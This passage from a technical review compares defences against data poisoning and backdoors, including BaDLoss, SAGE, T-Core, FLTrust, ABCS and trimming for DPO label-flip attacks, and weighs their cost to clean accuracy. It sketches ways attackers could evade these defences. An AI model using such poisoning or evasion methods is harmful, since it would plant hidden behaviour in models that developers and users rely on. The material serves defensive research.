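Guo and colleagues also designed attacks against their own method. They combined a clean-label attack, which gets past the label check, with cover samples, which weaken the weights. The combined attack had a success rate of only 2%, because clean-label triggers are already hard for models to learn and the cover samples made them harder.

They then trained a generator to produce a trigger that moves any image's features close to the target class average. PGRL therefore treats poisoned images from the target class as ordinary, while the trigger makes the features of images from other classes resemble those of the target class. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack success rate was 66% with PGRL and 71% without a defence.

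However, the same trigger had an ASR of 64% when PGRL trained on clean data, so poisoning added only two points. The trigger mostly exploits features that any model trained on these images would learn, which makes it closer to an adversarial example, an input altered to fool a normal model. Weighting the training data cannot remove a weakness that exists without poison. Guo and colleagues left out the clean-label attack Narcissus because it also relies partly on such features, so their tests still have a gap.

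### Comparing loss histories

A defence that looks only for samples learned early misses any attack whose samples are learned late, and vice versa. This is more serious if several attackers poison the same dataset, as could happen with data collected from the internet. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*, trained models on data poisoned by up to seven attacks at once. The models learned all the attacks, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

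Their defence, BaDLoss, flags samples whose loss develops unusually in either direction. It trains a model for 30% of the normal number of passes and records the loss of every sample after each pass. This gives each sample a loss history s, which BaDLoss compares with those of 250 samples known to be clean. The anomaly score adds up the logarithms of the distances to the 50 nearest clean histories:

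score(i) = Σ ln(‖s_i − s_g‖ + 10⁻⁸)

BaDLoss then discards the 40% of samples with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest, which in effect gives each sample a trust weight of 0 or 1.

Tracking a sample's loss throughout training gives information that measuring it once does not. On CIFAR-10, samples poisoned by Narcissus had a higher loss than clean ones until the tenth pass through the data and a lower loss afterwards. Samples poisoned with a single-pixel trigger had a higher loss than clean ones throughout.

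The table gives clean accuracy and then average ASR, in percent, with all the attacks present together. GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and Imagenette is a small set of larger photographs in ten classes. CBD is the defence that tries to suppress the backdoor during training.

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | No defence | ABL | CBD | BaDLoss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8% | 91.8 / 81.1 | 90.7 / 63.9 | 70.8 / 15.1 | 88.4 / 8.0 |
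| GTSRB | 10% | 97.1 / 89.2 | 97.1 / 86.2 | 72.0 / 9.7 | 94.8 / 10.3 |
| Imagenette | 9% | 90.9 / 72.8 | 88.1 / 32.8 | 58.7 / 25.5 | 85.6 / 19.2 |
| ImageNet | 0.28% | 58.0 / 88.6 | – | – | 54.5 / 15.6 |

Alex and colleagues used a modified ABL that discards the 15% of samples with the lowest loss and retrains, because the original unlearning step was unstable in their tests. They suggest that ABL does badly because the lowest-loss samples can all come from the attack the model learns fastest, so ABL misses the others.

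The averages for BaDLoss hide some failures. Against a clean-label attack that adds faint stripes, it reduced the ASR only from 45.4% to 33.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.5% to 53.2% on Imagenette. It did much better against Narcissus, the other clean-label attack, cutting the ASR from 99.9% to 7.8%. The CIFAR-10 average is also uncertain, because a second table in the same paper gives 11.4% for the same settings. Most of the difference comes from one attack, whose ASR is 29.7% in that table instead of 6.2%.

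BaDLoss ranks samples rather imprecisely. On CIFAR-10 it discards 40% of the training data, or 20,000 images, to remove about 4,000 poisoned ones, so at least four-fifths of what it discards is clean. Discarding less doesn't work, because the average ASR was 33% when BaDLoss discarded 30% of the data, 60% at 20% and 82% at 10%. Alex and colleagues chose the 40% cut-off using the ASR on CIFAR-10, which a real defender can't measure, though they kept it unchanged for the other datasets.

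Clean samples from rare classes are more likely to look unusual. On GTSRB, BaDLoss discarded 52.5% of the clean images in the smallest classes, but 25.5% in the largest. Alex and colleagues suggested including a fixed number of known-clean samples from each class in the reference set, but did not test this.

The experiments on BaDLoss also did not include an attack designed to evade it. The most direct attack would make poisoned samples imitate the loss histories of clean ones, for example by optimising the trigger on a substitute model. A simpler option might be to adjust the poisoning rate, which affects how fast models learn a trigger. At some rate, models may learn the poisoned samples about as fast as clean ones.

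### A reference set that is not clean

All these methods assume that the defender's reference samples are clean. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe earlier experiments in which five defences of this kind failed when less than 1% of the reference set was poisoned. One of them did worse than random selection when a single image among 100 was poisoned. Checking by eye offers little protection against clean-label poison. In one test, 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the samples that attackers had altered without changing the label.

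PGRL may be just as sensitive to contaminated reference data, because its weights depend on the nearest reference sample. If one of the ten reference trucks had a white square, other photographs with the square could lie close to it and get full weight. Guo and colleagues tested smaller reference sets but not contaminated ones.

SAGE uses poisoned samples that the defender finds during checking, instead of throwing them away. A network trained on a separate dataset computes how similar each training image is to the verified ones. SAGE then estimates the chance that the image is poisoned as a weighted average over the verified samples, where g is 1 for a poisoned sample and 0 for a clean one:

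Σ exp(τ · similarity_j) · g_j / Σ exp(τ · similarity_j)

Here τ controls how strongly the closest samples dominate. A clean reference set shows only what normal data looks like, so a defence that uses it has to treat every unusual sample as suspect. Adding a few confirmed poisoned samples also shows where the attack lies in feature space.

Han and colleagues tested SAGE on seven clean-label attacks. Three of them use no trigger and aim to make the model misclassify one particular test image. Against these, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and discarded less than 2% of the training data. Against the four backdoor attacks, the only other defence with a much lower attack success rate than SAGE discarded so much data that accuracy fell below 50%. These are good results for clean-label poison, where most trust signals are weak, but they require the defender to have already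 caught some samples from the attack.

### A trusted core built from the poisoned data

A defender without verified data can try to find a clean subset inside the poisoned dataset. *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does this for users who download a pretrained image model and have the resources to train only a small part of it. Either the model or the new training data may contain a backdoor.

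Signals based on early learning fail when most of the network is frozen. The model learned poisoned traffic signs about as fast as clean ones, or more slowly. None of the 1,960 images ABL isolated was poisoned, and unlearning them cut accuracy from 78% to 38%. Confusion training also failed on CIFAR-10, where it had 1,000 samples known to be clean but detected none of the poisoned samples.

The T-Core method is based on the idea that a few certainly clean samples are easier to find than all the poisoned ones. Within each class, it groups the samples by their features at several layers of the network and keeps only those that belong to the largest group at every layer. From these it selects up to 1% of the class, choosing the samples whose nearest neighbours change least from layer to layer.

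T-Core then enlarges this core to 10% of the dataset. To do this, it trains the model on the remaining data while also training it on core samples with random wrong labels. This disrupts the ordinary features but not the trigger, so the samples with the highest loss are clean. T-Core adds these to the core. It also uses the core to find the parts of the pretrained model that contribute least to the clean task, and retrains them from scratch. Finally, it adds more samples in stages until the model is training on 90% of the data.

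The initial selection was fully clean in 212 of 225 tests, which covered five datasets and a range of attacks that poisoned 10% to 30% of the target class. The selection relies on clean samples being the majority in each class. If a clean-label attack poisoned most of its target class, the largest group could consist of poisoned samples.

### Trust in contributors

Trust can also apply to the people or organisations that supply the data. In federated learning, participants keep their data on their own devices, train a shared model locally and send only the parameter changes to a server. The server can't inspect individual samples, but it can decide how much weight to give each participant's update. The standard method, FedAvg, weights each update by the amount of data the participant trained on.

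FLTrust instead compares the updates with one that the server computes on its own small clean dataset. If Δ_0 is the server's update and Δ_k is that of participant k, the trust score is

s_k = max(0, cos(Δ_k, Δ_0))

The cosine is 1 if the two updates point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. FLTrust rescales all updates to the length of the server's, which prevents anyone from gaining influence by sending a very large update. It then averages them, using the scores as weights. This is similar to the rule of Ren and colleagues, but it weights participants instead of samples.

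In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) measured these scores on a model that sorts sketches into ten classes. Ten participants trained only its last layer for 50 rounds, and the server had 1,000 clean sketches. Malicious participants added a trigger to 20% of their samples and labelled those samples "donut".

| Malicious participants | Trust, honest | Trust, malicious | Malicious weight, FedAvg | Malicious weight, FLTrust | ASR, FedAvg | ASR, FLTrust |
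|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.385 | 0.187 | 9.8% | 5.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 0.419 | 0.219 | 34.3% | 18.2% | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.429 | 0.159 | 50.1% | 26.6% | 31.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 of 10 | – | 0.250 | 100% | 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% |

FLTrust kept the attack success rate at 4% or below with up to half of the participants malicious, and clean accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the runs without an attack. But no participant's trust score fell to zero. Four-fifths of a malicious participant's samples were clean, so its update mostly agreed with the server's. The server's sketches contain no trigger, so the score mainly reflects how well the participant's update improves performance on the ordinary task.

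FLTrust roughly halved the weight of malicious participants, but the attack success rate (ASR) fell by much more than half. Perifanis and Pavlidis attribute part of this to the rescaling. The ASR was still rising slowly when training ended. With five malicious participants, it rose from 3.0% to 4.0% over the last ten rounds.

Even honest participants had trust scores of only about 0.4, and their data varied. Someone with unusual but genuine data could therefore lose influence just as an attacker would. An attacker could probably raise its score by poisoning a smaller share of its samples. In a related test, malicious participants relabelled circles as donuts. Their trust was highest, at 0.285, when they held few circles and so had little to relabel.

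When every participant was malicious, FLTrust hardly helped, because its trust scores only divide influence among the updates participants send. The server falls back on its own update only if every score is zero, which never happened in these runs.

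## What it costs to misjudge clean samples

A rule that lowers the weight of suspicious samples also lowers the weight of some clean ones, which leaves the model with less to learn from. If the rule rejects some kinds of clean sample more often than others, it also distorts the task the model learns.

Suppose a rule catches 95% of the 500 poisoned photographs in the earlier example and wrongly rejects 10% of the 9,500 clean ones. It rejects 475 poisoned photographs and 950 clean ones, so two thirds of the rejected photographs are clean. The remaining data has 8,550 clean photographs and 25 poisoned ones, and the poisoning rate has fallen from 5% to 0.29%. That may or may not be low enough. In Guo and colleagues' tests, a rate of 0.3% still gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 99%, but that rate meant 150 poisoned images, six times as many as remain in this example.

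Some real detectors do better than this, and others do worse. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, filter a language model's fine-tuning data by rejecting samples whose gradients spread over unusually many directions. On WebQA, a set of factual questions of which 10% were poisoned, GradSentry caught all the poison, but its scores imply that it also rejected 8–10% of the clean samples. CUBE, an older clustering method, rejected 20–23%. Averaged over four attacks, accuracy was 41.4% without a defence, 40.8% with GradSentry and 38.2% with CUBE. A third method, GraCeFul, rejected no clean samples but reached only 39.7%, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. *Backdoor Poisoned Sample Detection via Reverse Forgetting* (Yan and You, 2026) reports a method that wrongly flagged only 0.06% of clean images across four well-known attacks, which would be about six photographs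 in the photograph example.

### How weights change what the model learns

Training with weights is equivalent to training on data in which some samples are more common than they really are. If w(x, y) is the average weight of clean samples with input x and label y, the model learns from the distribution

P_w(x, y) = w(x, y) · P(x, y) / (average weight)

If every kind of sample has the same average weight, w cancels and the distribution stays the same. When the 950 lost photographs are spread evenly, each class keeps 90% of its clean photographs, and the only harm is a smaller dataset.

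Now suppose that all 950 are trucks, so only 50 of the 1,000 real trucks remain. Take a blurred photograph that has a 60% chance of showing a truck and a 40% chance of showing an automobile. Trucks now have an average weight of 0.05 and automobiles a weight of 1, so the probability the model should learn for "truck" is

0.05 · 0.6 / (0.05 · 0.6 + 1 · 0.4) = 0.07

The model will classify the photograph of a truck as an automobile. Overall clean accuracy doesn't show the full damage, because a model that misclassified every truck would lose only ten percentage points on a test set with ten equally sized classes.

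Discarding clean samples can also undo the defence if the losses are concentrated in the target class. Before filtering, 500 of the 1,500 photographs labelled "truck" were poisoned, which is a third. After filtering, 25 of the remaining 75 are poisoned, which is still a third. With so few real trucks left, the white square may again be the easiest way to predict the label. If the discarded clean samples are instead spread evenly across classes, only 25 of 925 "truck" photographs are poisoned, or 2.7%. Rules that distrust easily learned samples risk concentrating the losses, which is why Zhao and Wressnegger gave HARVEY a step that recovers clean samples of the target class.

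These formulas describe the average loss, and a large network can behave differently. If it trains long enough, it can fit a sample with weight 0.2 almost as well as one with weight 1. A low positive weight may therefore only delay learning, whether the sample is clean or poisoned.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size measures how much data is left after weighting:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

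The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted samples whose average would be as precise as the weighted average, provided the samples are independent and their weights are unrelated to their losses. If 8,550 of 9,500 clean photographs have weight 1 and the other 950 have weight 0, the effective sample size is 8,550. If the 950 have weight 0.2 instead, it is about 8,900. If half of the 9,500 have weight 1 and half have weight 0.1, it is about 5,700.

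Very uneven weights can make the effective batch size tiny. Antibody's softmax can give one sample 148 times the weight of another. If one sample in a batch of eight has 148 times the weight of each of the other seven, the effective batch size is 1.1.

The formula gives an effective sample size of 8,550 whether the rule has rejected 950 trucks or 950 photographs at random, so it doesn't show which samples are missing. When it is calculated separately for each class, the effective sample size for real trucks is 50 in the first case and 900 in the second. A defender can't separate clean from poisoned samples in this calculation, but can still check whether one label has lost far more weight than the others.

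### Clean defence bias and the surviving attack

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, separate the harm a defence does from the harm the attack still does. They study language models that learn from preference pairs, each with a prompt, two answers and a label for the answer an annotator preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other one, compared with a reference model. The attacker flips the labels of up to K of the N pairs to steer the model towards a chosen behaviour. The same separation applies to any defence that reweights data, although this attack has no trigger and so isn't backdoor poisoning.

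Let g be the gradient of the average loss. The total error compares defended training on attacked data with ordinary training on clean data:

g(defended, attacked) − g(ordinary, clean) = [g(defended, clean) − g(ordinary, clean)] + [g(defended, attacked) − g(defended, clean)]

The first bracket is the clean defence bias, the change the defence would make even with correct labels. The second is the surviving attack effect. The equation holds for any fixed set of weights because g(defended, clean) is added once and subtracted once. In the photograph example, losing the 950 clean photographs adds to the clean defence bias, and the 25 remaining poisoned ones cause the surviving attack effect. Both terms are vectors, so they can partly cancel, but a defender can't rely on that.

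### Hard and soft trimming

Yang, Xu and Lai analyse a simple model in which an answer's score is a linear function of fixed features. Let v be the preferred answer's features minus the other answer's, p the probability the model gives to the original preference, and β a DPO parameter. The pair's gradient is −β(1 − p)v, which contains the same factor 1 − p as cross-entropy. If the attacker flips the label, the gradient becomes βpv, a change of βv whatever the model currently predicts.

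The defender can therefore calculate the largest effect of a flip, s = β‖v‖, before training starts. It doesn't depend on which answer has the "preferred" label, so the attacker can't disguise it by flipping. Hard trimming removes the K pairs with the highest s. Soft trimming keeps them, but gives the pair with rank r among these K the weight

w = exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ)

All other pairs have weight 1. Both methods lower the influence of the pairs that could do the most damage if flipped, without estimating whether any pair has been flipped.

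Let s_1, s_2 and so on be the values of s from largest to smallest, and let δ be the largest value among the pairs that hard trimming keeps. Then

clean defence bias ≤ (Kδ + s_1 + … + s_K)/N ≤ 4βK/N

surviving attack effect ≤ Kδ/(N − K)

Both limits grow with the share trimmed. Increasing that share from 10% to 30% raises the simple limit on the clean defence bias from 0.4β to 1.2β and the limit on the surviving effect from 0.11δ to 0.43δ.

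These limits don't prove that trimming is better than doing nothing. Without a defence, K flips can change the gradient by at most (s_1 + … + s_K)/N, and the limit on the clean defence bias includes all of that amount. The actual bias can be much smaller, because the trimmed and retained pairs may pull the model in similar directions. Yang, Xu and Lai say their guarantee doesn't rank the methods. It also applies only to this type of linear model, and only if training stays within a limited region and K is at least the true number of flips.

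They also test a penalty that pulls the model back towards its starting point. The penalty limits how far an attack can move the model, but it also limits how far clean data can move it, so it adds to the clean defence bias.

### How the trade-off plays out in experiments

The main experiment uses 160,000 preference pairs collected from Reddit, with 30% of the labels flipped. The trimming methods assume K = 48,000, the true number of flips. The "clean data" column shows their results with the same K when no labels are flipped. Results are given as the KL divergence between the resulting model and one trained normally on clean data, averaged over sets of 100 candidate answers. Zero means the two models agree perfectly. The divergence does not measure the quality of the answers.

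| Training | Clean data | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Hard trimming | 0.018 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft trimming | 0.007 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Penalty only | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Hard trimming and penalty | – | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Noise-corrected loss | – | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
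| Loss with weight p | 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |

When the attacker flips exactly the pairs with the highest impact, hard trimming removes every flipped pair. The remaining distance of 0.018 is the same as on clean data, so all of it is clean defence bias. Soft trimming has less than half this bias, but lets part of the attack through. Its effective sample size is about 139,000 pairs, compared with 112,000 for hard trimming.

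The targeted attack instead chooses flips that together push the model in a particular direction. Only 42% of these flips are among the 48,000 pairs that hard trimming removes, so more than half of those pairs are clean. Trimming lowers the share of flipped pairs only from 30% to 25%, and the result is worse than with no defence. The penalty provides most of the protection, and adding hard trimming reduces the distance by another 9%.

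The last two rows are methods built for other problems. The noise-corrected loss subtracts the average error that random flips at a known rate would cause. It is the best method in the table against random flips and the worst against targeted ones. The last row is an existing DPO variant that gives less weight to pairs with a high loss. At the setting used here, the weight equals the label probability p, so the loss moves the model in the same direction as mean absolute error (MAE). It did worse than ordinary DPO under all three attacks. Yang, Xu and Lai suggest that the attacked pairs may have become the easy ones, in which case this weighting favours them.

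Another test, with the penalty switched on, compared trimming the highest-impact pairs with trimming the same number at random. Random trimming moved the model less on clean data, by 0.0086, and did better against random flips. Trimming by impact did better against the other two attacks. The highest-impact clean pairs were therefore more valuable than average, so trimming high-impact pairs is worthwhile only if the attacker has flipped enough of them.

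### Guessing the size of the attack

A defender rarely knows K. In three smaller datasets, Yang, Xu and Lai ran a targeted attack on 20% of the pairs and varied the share that the defender assumed was poisoned. The table shows how far the model trained with hard trimming was from the clean-trained model, first without the penalty and then with it. These distances cover only two candidate answers per prompt, so they can't be compared with those in the previous table.

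| Assumed share | Reddit pairs | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no trimming) | 0.074 / 0.039 | 0.082 / 0.064 | 0.048 / 0.030 |
| 8% | 0.081 / 0.038 | 0.087 / 0.063 | 0.052 / 0.030 |
| 16% | 0.088 / 0.038 | 0.098 / 0.064 | 0.056 / 0.029 |
| 32% | 0.089 / 0.036 | 0.110 / 0.063 | 0.060 / 0.029 |

Without the penalty, trimming more made the result worse, even though the attack was real. When the researchers used a clean-trained model to choose the assumed share for hard trimming, the best share was 0% in eight of nine runs. With the penalty, the assumed share made little difference. So a safe upper limit on the number of flips is not necessarily a good setting, even though the guarantee requires one.

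A defence can also do more harm than a weak attack. When the attacker flipped only 5% of the labels, ordinary DPO ended 0.010 to 0.015 from the clean-trained model, while the methods with the penalty ended 0.023 to 0.039 away, at least twice as far. The penalty clearly helped against attacks on 20% or 30% of the labels.

### Too much distrust in the honeypot defence

The honeypot defence has a similar setting, the cut-off for the ratio of the two models' losses. A higher cut-off makes the defence ignore more samples. Tang and colleagues varied the cut-off on two sets of film reviews. The results below are in percent, and the error is 100 minus the clean accuracy.

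| Cut-off | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 error | SST-2 ASR | IMDB accuracy | IMDB error | IMDB ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.6 | 6.4 | 34.6 | 93.4 | 6.6 | 46.3 |
| 0.1 | 93.7 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 93.7 | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| 0.2 | 93.3 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 93.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.4 | 83.5 | 16.5 | 13.4 | 87.3 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| 0.8 | 67.1 | 32.9 | 30.3 | 63.1 | 36.9 | 34.8 |

At 0.05, some poisoned reviews keep their full weight and the backdoor partly survives. At 0.4 and 0.8, accuracy collapses. The best range is narrow, and a defender can't find its lower end by measuring clean accuracy, which looks normal at 0.05 and hardly changes between there and 0.2.

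The ASR also rises at high cut-offs, even though the rule should be removing more of the poison. Tang and colleagues don't explain this, but judging by the error columns, the cause may be ordinary misclassification. With two classes, a model that misclassifies a negative review calls it positive, which counts as a successful attack if "positive" is the target label. From a cut-off of 0.1 upwards, the ASR stays within six points of the ordinary error rate, so the model at 0.8 may have no backdoor at all and simply be bad at classifying reviews. At 0.05, however, the ASR is far above the error rate.

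Another possible explanation is that when few clean reviews are left, any poisoned ones that get through have more influence. To tell the two explanations apart, a tester could measure how often the model gives the target label to the same reviews without the trigger. Only the increase caused by the trigger is evidence of a backdoor.

Accuracy probably drops because of the kind of review that remains. Suppose 100 reviews contain the word "wonderful", of which 80 are positive, and the honeypot gives each an 80% chance of being positive. Its loss is 0.22 on the positive reviews and 1.61 on the negative ones. If the main model is still guessing, its loss is 0.69, so the ratios of the honeypot's loss to the main model's are 0.32 and 2.3. A cut-off of 0.2 keeps all 100 reviews. A cut-off of 0.4 removes the 80 positive ones, so the main model sees "wonderful" only in negative reviews and learns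 the opposite of its usual meaning.

### Which clean samples lose weight

Rules that treat quick learning as a sign of poison, such as the honeypot, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) and HARVEY, mostly misjudge easy samples. Typical photographs, reviews with obvious wording and clean samples of the target class are the most likely to lose weight.

Noise-robust losses can misjudge clean samples to whose correct labels the model assigns low probability, such as unusual photographs. Rules that flag unusual features or loss histories also tend to reject rare samples, as BaDLoss did in the smallest traffic-sign classes.

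Losing rare samples is likely to be worse than losing the same number of typical ones. Vitaly Feldman explained why in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020). Real datasets often contain many kinds of example that appear only once or a few times. The model may have to memorise their labels to get similar cases right later, because nothing else in the data supplies the answer. With only one example of a kind, the model also can't distinguish a correct but unusual label from a wrong one.

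If a certain kind of truck appears once in 10,000 training photographs, it's reasonable to guess that it will appear about once in 10,000 future ones, so rejecting that photograph hardly matters. But a rule that rejects 950 photographs, each the only one of its kind, could affect up to about 9% of future cases, while rejecting 950 near-copies of photographs that remain in the dataset might affect none.

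### Keeping only the uncertain samples

*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) uses this difference. A coreset is a small part of a dataset that trains a model nearly as well as the whole. Samples the model already classifies with confidence add little to training, and an image classifier's predictions on poisoned samples quickly become confident. The paper's method, ABCS, therefore keeps the samples on which predictions stay uncertain, and doesn't try to keep every clean one.

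It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the prediction:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

The measurement depends on how the model spreads its probability over the classes, not on the written label. ABCS rescales the values to between 0 and 1 after each pass through the data and averages them over 40 passes, because the gap between clean and poisoned samples narrows late in training and makes a measurement from a single pass unreliable.

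ABCS first trains for ten passes to decide how many samples to keep. In each of the next 40 passes, it trains on the whole dataset, then makes the model less certain about samples whose entropy is above a threshold by training on softened labels, with a target of 0.19 for the labelled class and 0.09 for each of the other nine. This separates the uncertain samples further from the poisoned ones, which helps against triggers that the model learns slowly. Finally, ABCS trains a new model on the samples with the highest average entropy.

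On CIFAR-10, ABCS kept 54–58% of the data, and at most 0.54% of what it kept was poisoned. Averaged over eight attacks, clean accuracy was 94.4%, the same as without a defence, and the ASR was 1.8%. The highest ASR was 5.7%, for the AdapBlend attack, which uses cover samples. With HARVEY, the average ASR was 75.4% for AdapBlend and 39.6% for an attack with a low-frequency trigger. HARVEY's earlier record of stopping every attack therefore depended partly on which attacks were tested.

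Discarding over 40% of a dataset can thus have almost no effect on accuracy if the discarded samples are redundant, but discarding too much lowers it. In a simpler version with a fixed coreset size, keeping half of the data gave an accuracy of 94.7%, and keeping 30% gave 90.9%.

CIFAR-10 is a favourable test for ABCS because it has few labelling errors. Entropy ignores the label, so ABCS can't tell a difficult photograph with a correct label from one with an honest mistake, and mislabelled photographs are often difficult. If 10% of a dataset's labels were wrong and ABCS kept all of those samples in a coreset of 55%, the error rate in the coreset would be 18%. A dataset with both honest mistakes and poison would be hard to defend, because a noise-robust loss could favour the poison and ABCS could favour the mistakes.

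### Tests on unpoisoned data and on subgroups

The most direct way to measure clean defence bias is to run a defence on unpoisoned data. Most of the papers Abad and colleagues reviewed don't discuss what happens without an attack, although newer papers do so more often. Zhao and Wressnegger ran six defences on unpoisoned data. The table gives clean accuracy in percent.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny-ImageNet |
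|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.6 | 98.4 | 62.2 |
| ABL | 83.4 | 91.8 | 37.5 |
| DBD | 92.3 | 93.4 | 51.8 |
| CBD | 92.9 | 80.5 | 51.0 |
| VaB | 94.2 | 92.5 | 58.9 |
| HARVEY | 93.8 | 98.0 | 60.9 |
| ABCS | 94.8 | 98.1 | 61.2 |

ABL lost 11 points of accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 and 25 on clean Tiny-ImageNet. Its average accuracy on poisoned CIFAR-10 was higher in the same study, at 88.6%. A likely reason is that ABL always unlearns some samples, even when none are poisoned. It then unlearns the clean images that the model learned most easily, which damages the ordinary task. When the data is poisoned, most of the unlearned samples share a trigger, so unlearning them mainly damages the backdoor. A test on poisoned data alone would therefore underestimate how much accuracy ABL loses on clean data.

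One dataset isn't enough either. CBD lost less than two points on CIFAR-10 but 18 on GTSRB, whose classes differ widely in size.

Combined scores can hide these losses. The defence effectiveness rate (DER) is

DER = (1 + fall in ASR − fall in clean accuracy)/2

with a rise in accuracy or in ASR counted as zero. Against a patch trigger on Tiny-ImageNet, ABL reduced the ASR to zero and clean accuracy from 61.8% to 47.1%. Its DER was still 92.7%, although the model had lost almost a quarter of its accuracy. Shen et al. (2025), in *Bi-Perspective Splitting Defense*, report an average DER over 20% better than that of earlier defences for a method that judges samples by both their meaning and their loss. That figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from stopping attacks and how much from keeping accuracy.

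Evaluations should also report accuracy by class. Zhao and Wressnegger did this for ABCS on CIFAR-10 and found about the same pattern across classes as with ordinary training on clean data. But the classes in CIFAR-10 are all the same size, so this result provides little evidence about rare classes.

Even per-class accuracy can hide errors on a subgroup. Suppose 2% of the truck photographs were taken at night and a rule rejects them all. If the model then gets every truck at night wrong, accuracy on trucks falls by at most two points and overall accuracy by 0.2 points, about as much as it varies between training runs. A defender would notice only with a separate test set of night-time truck photographs, and would have to suspect in advance that this group was at risk.
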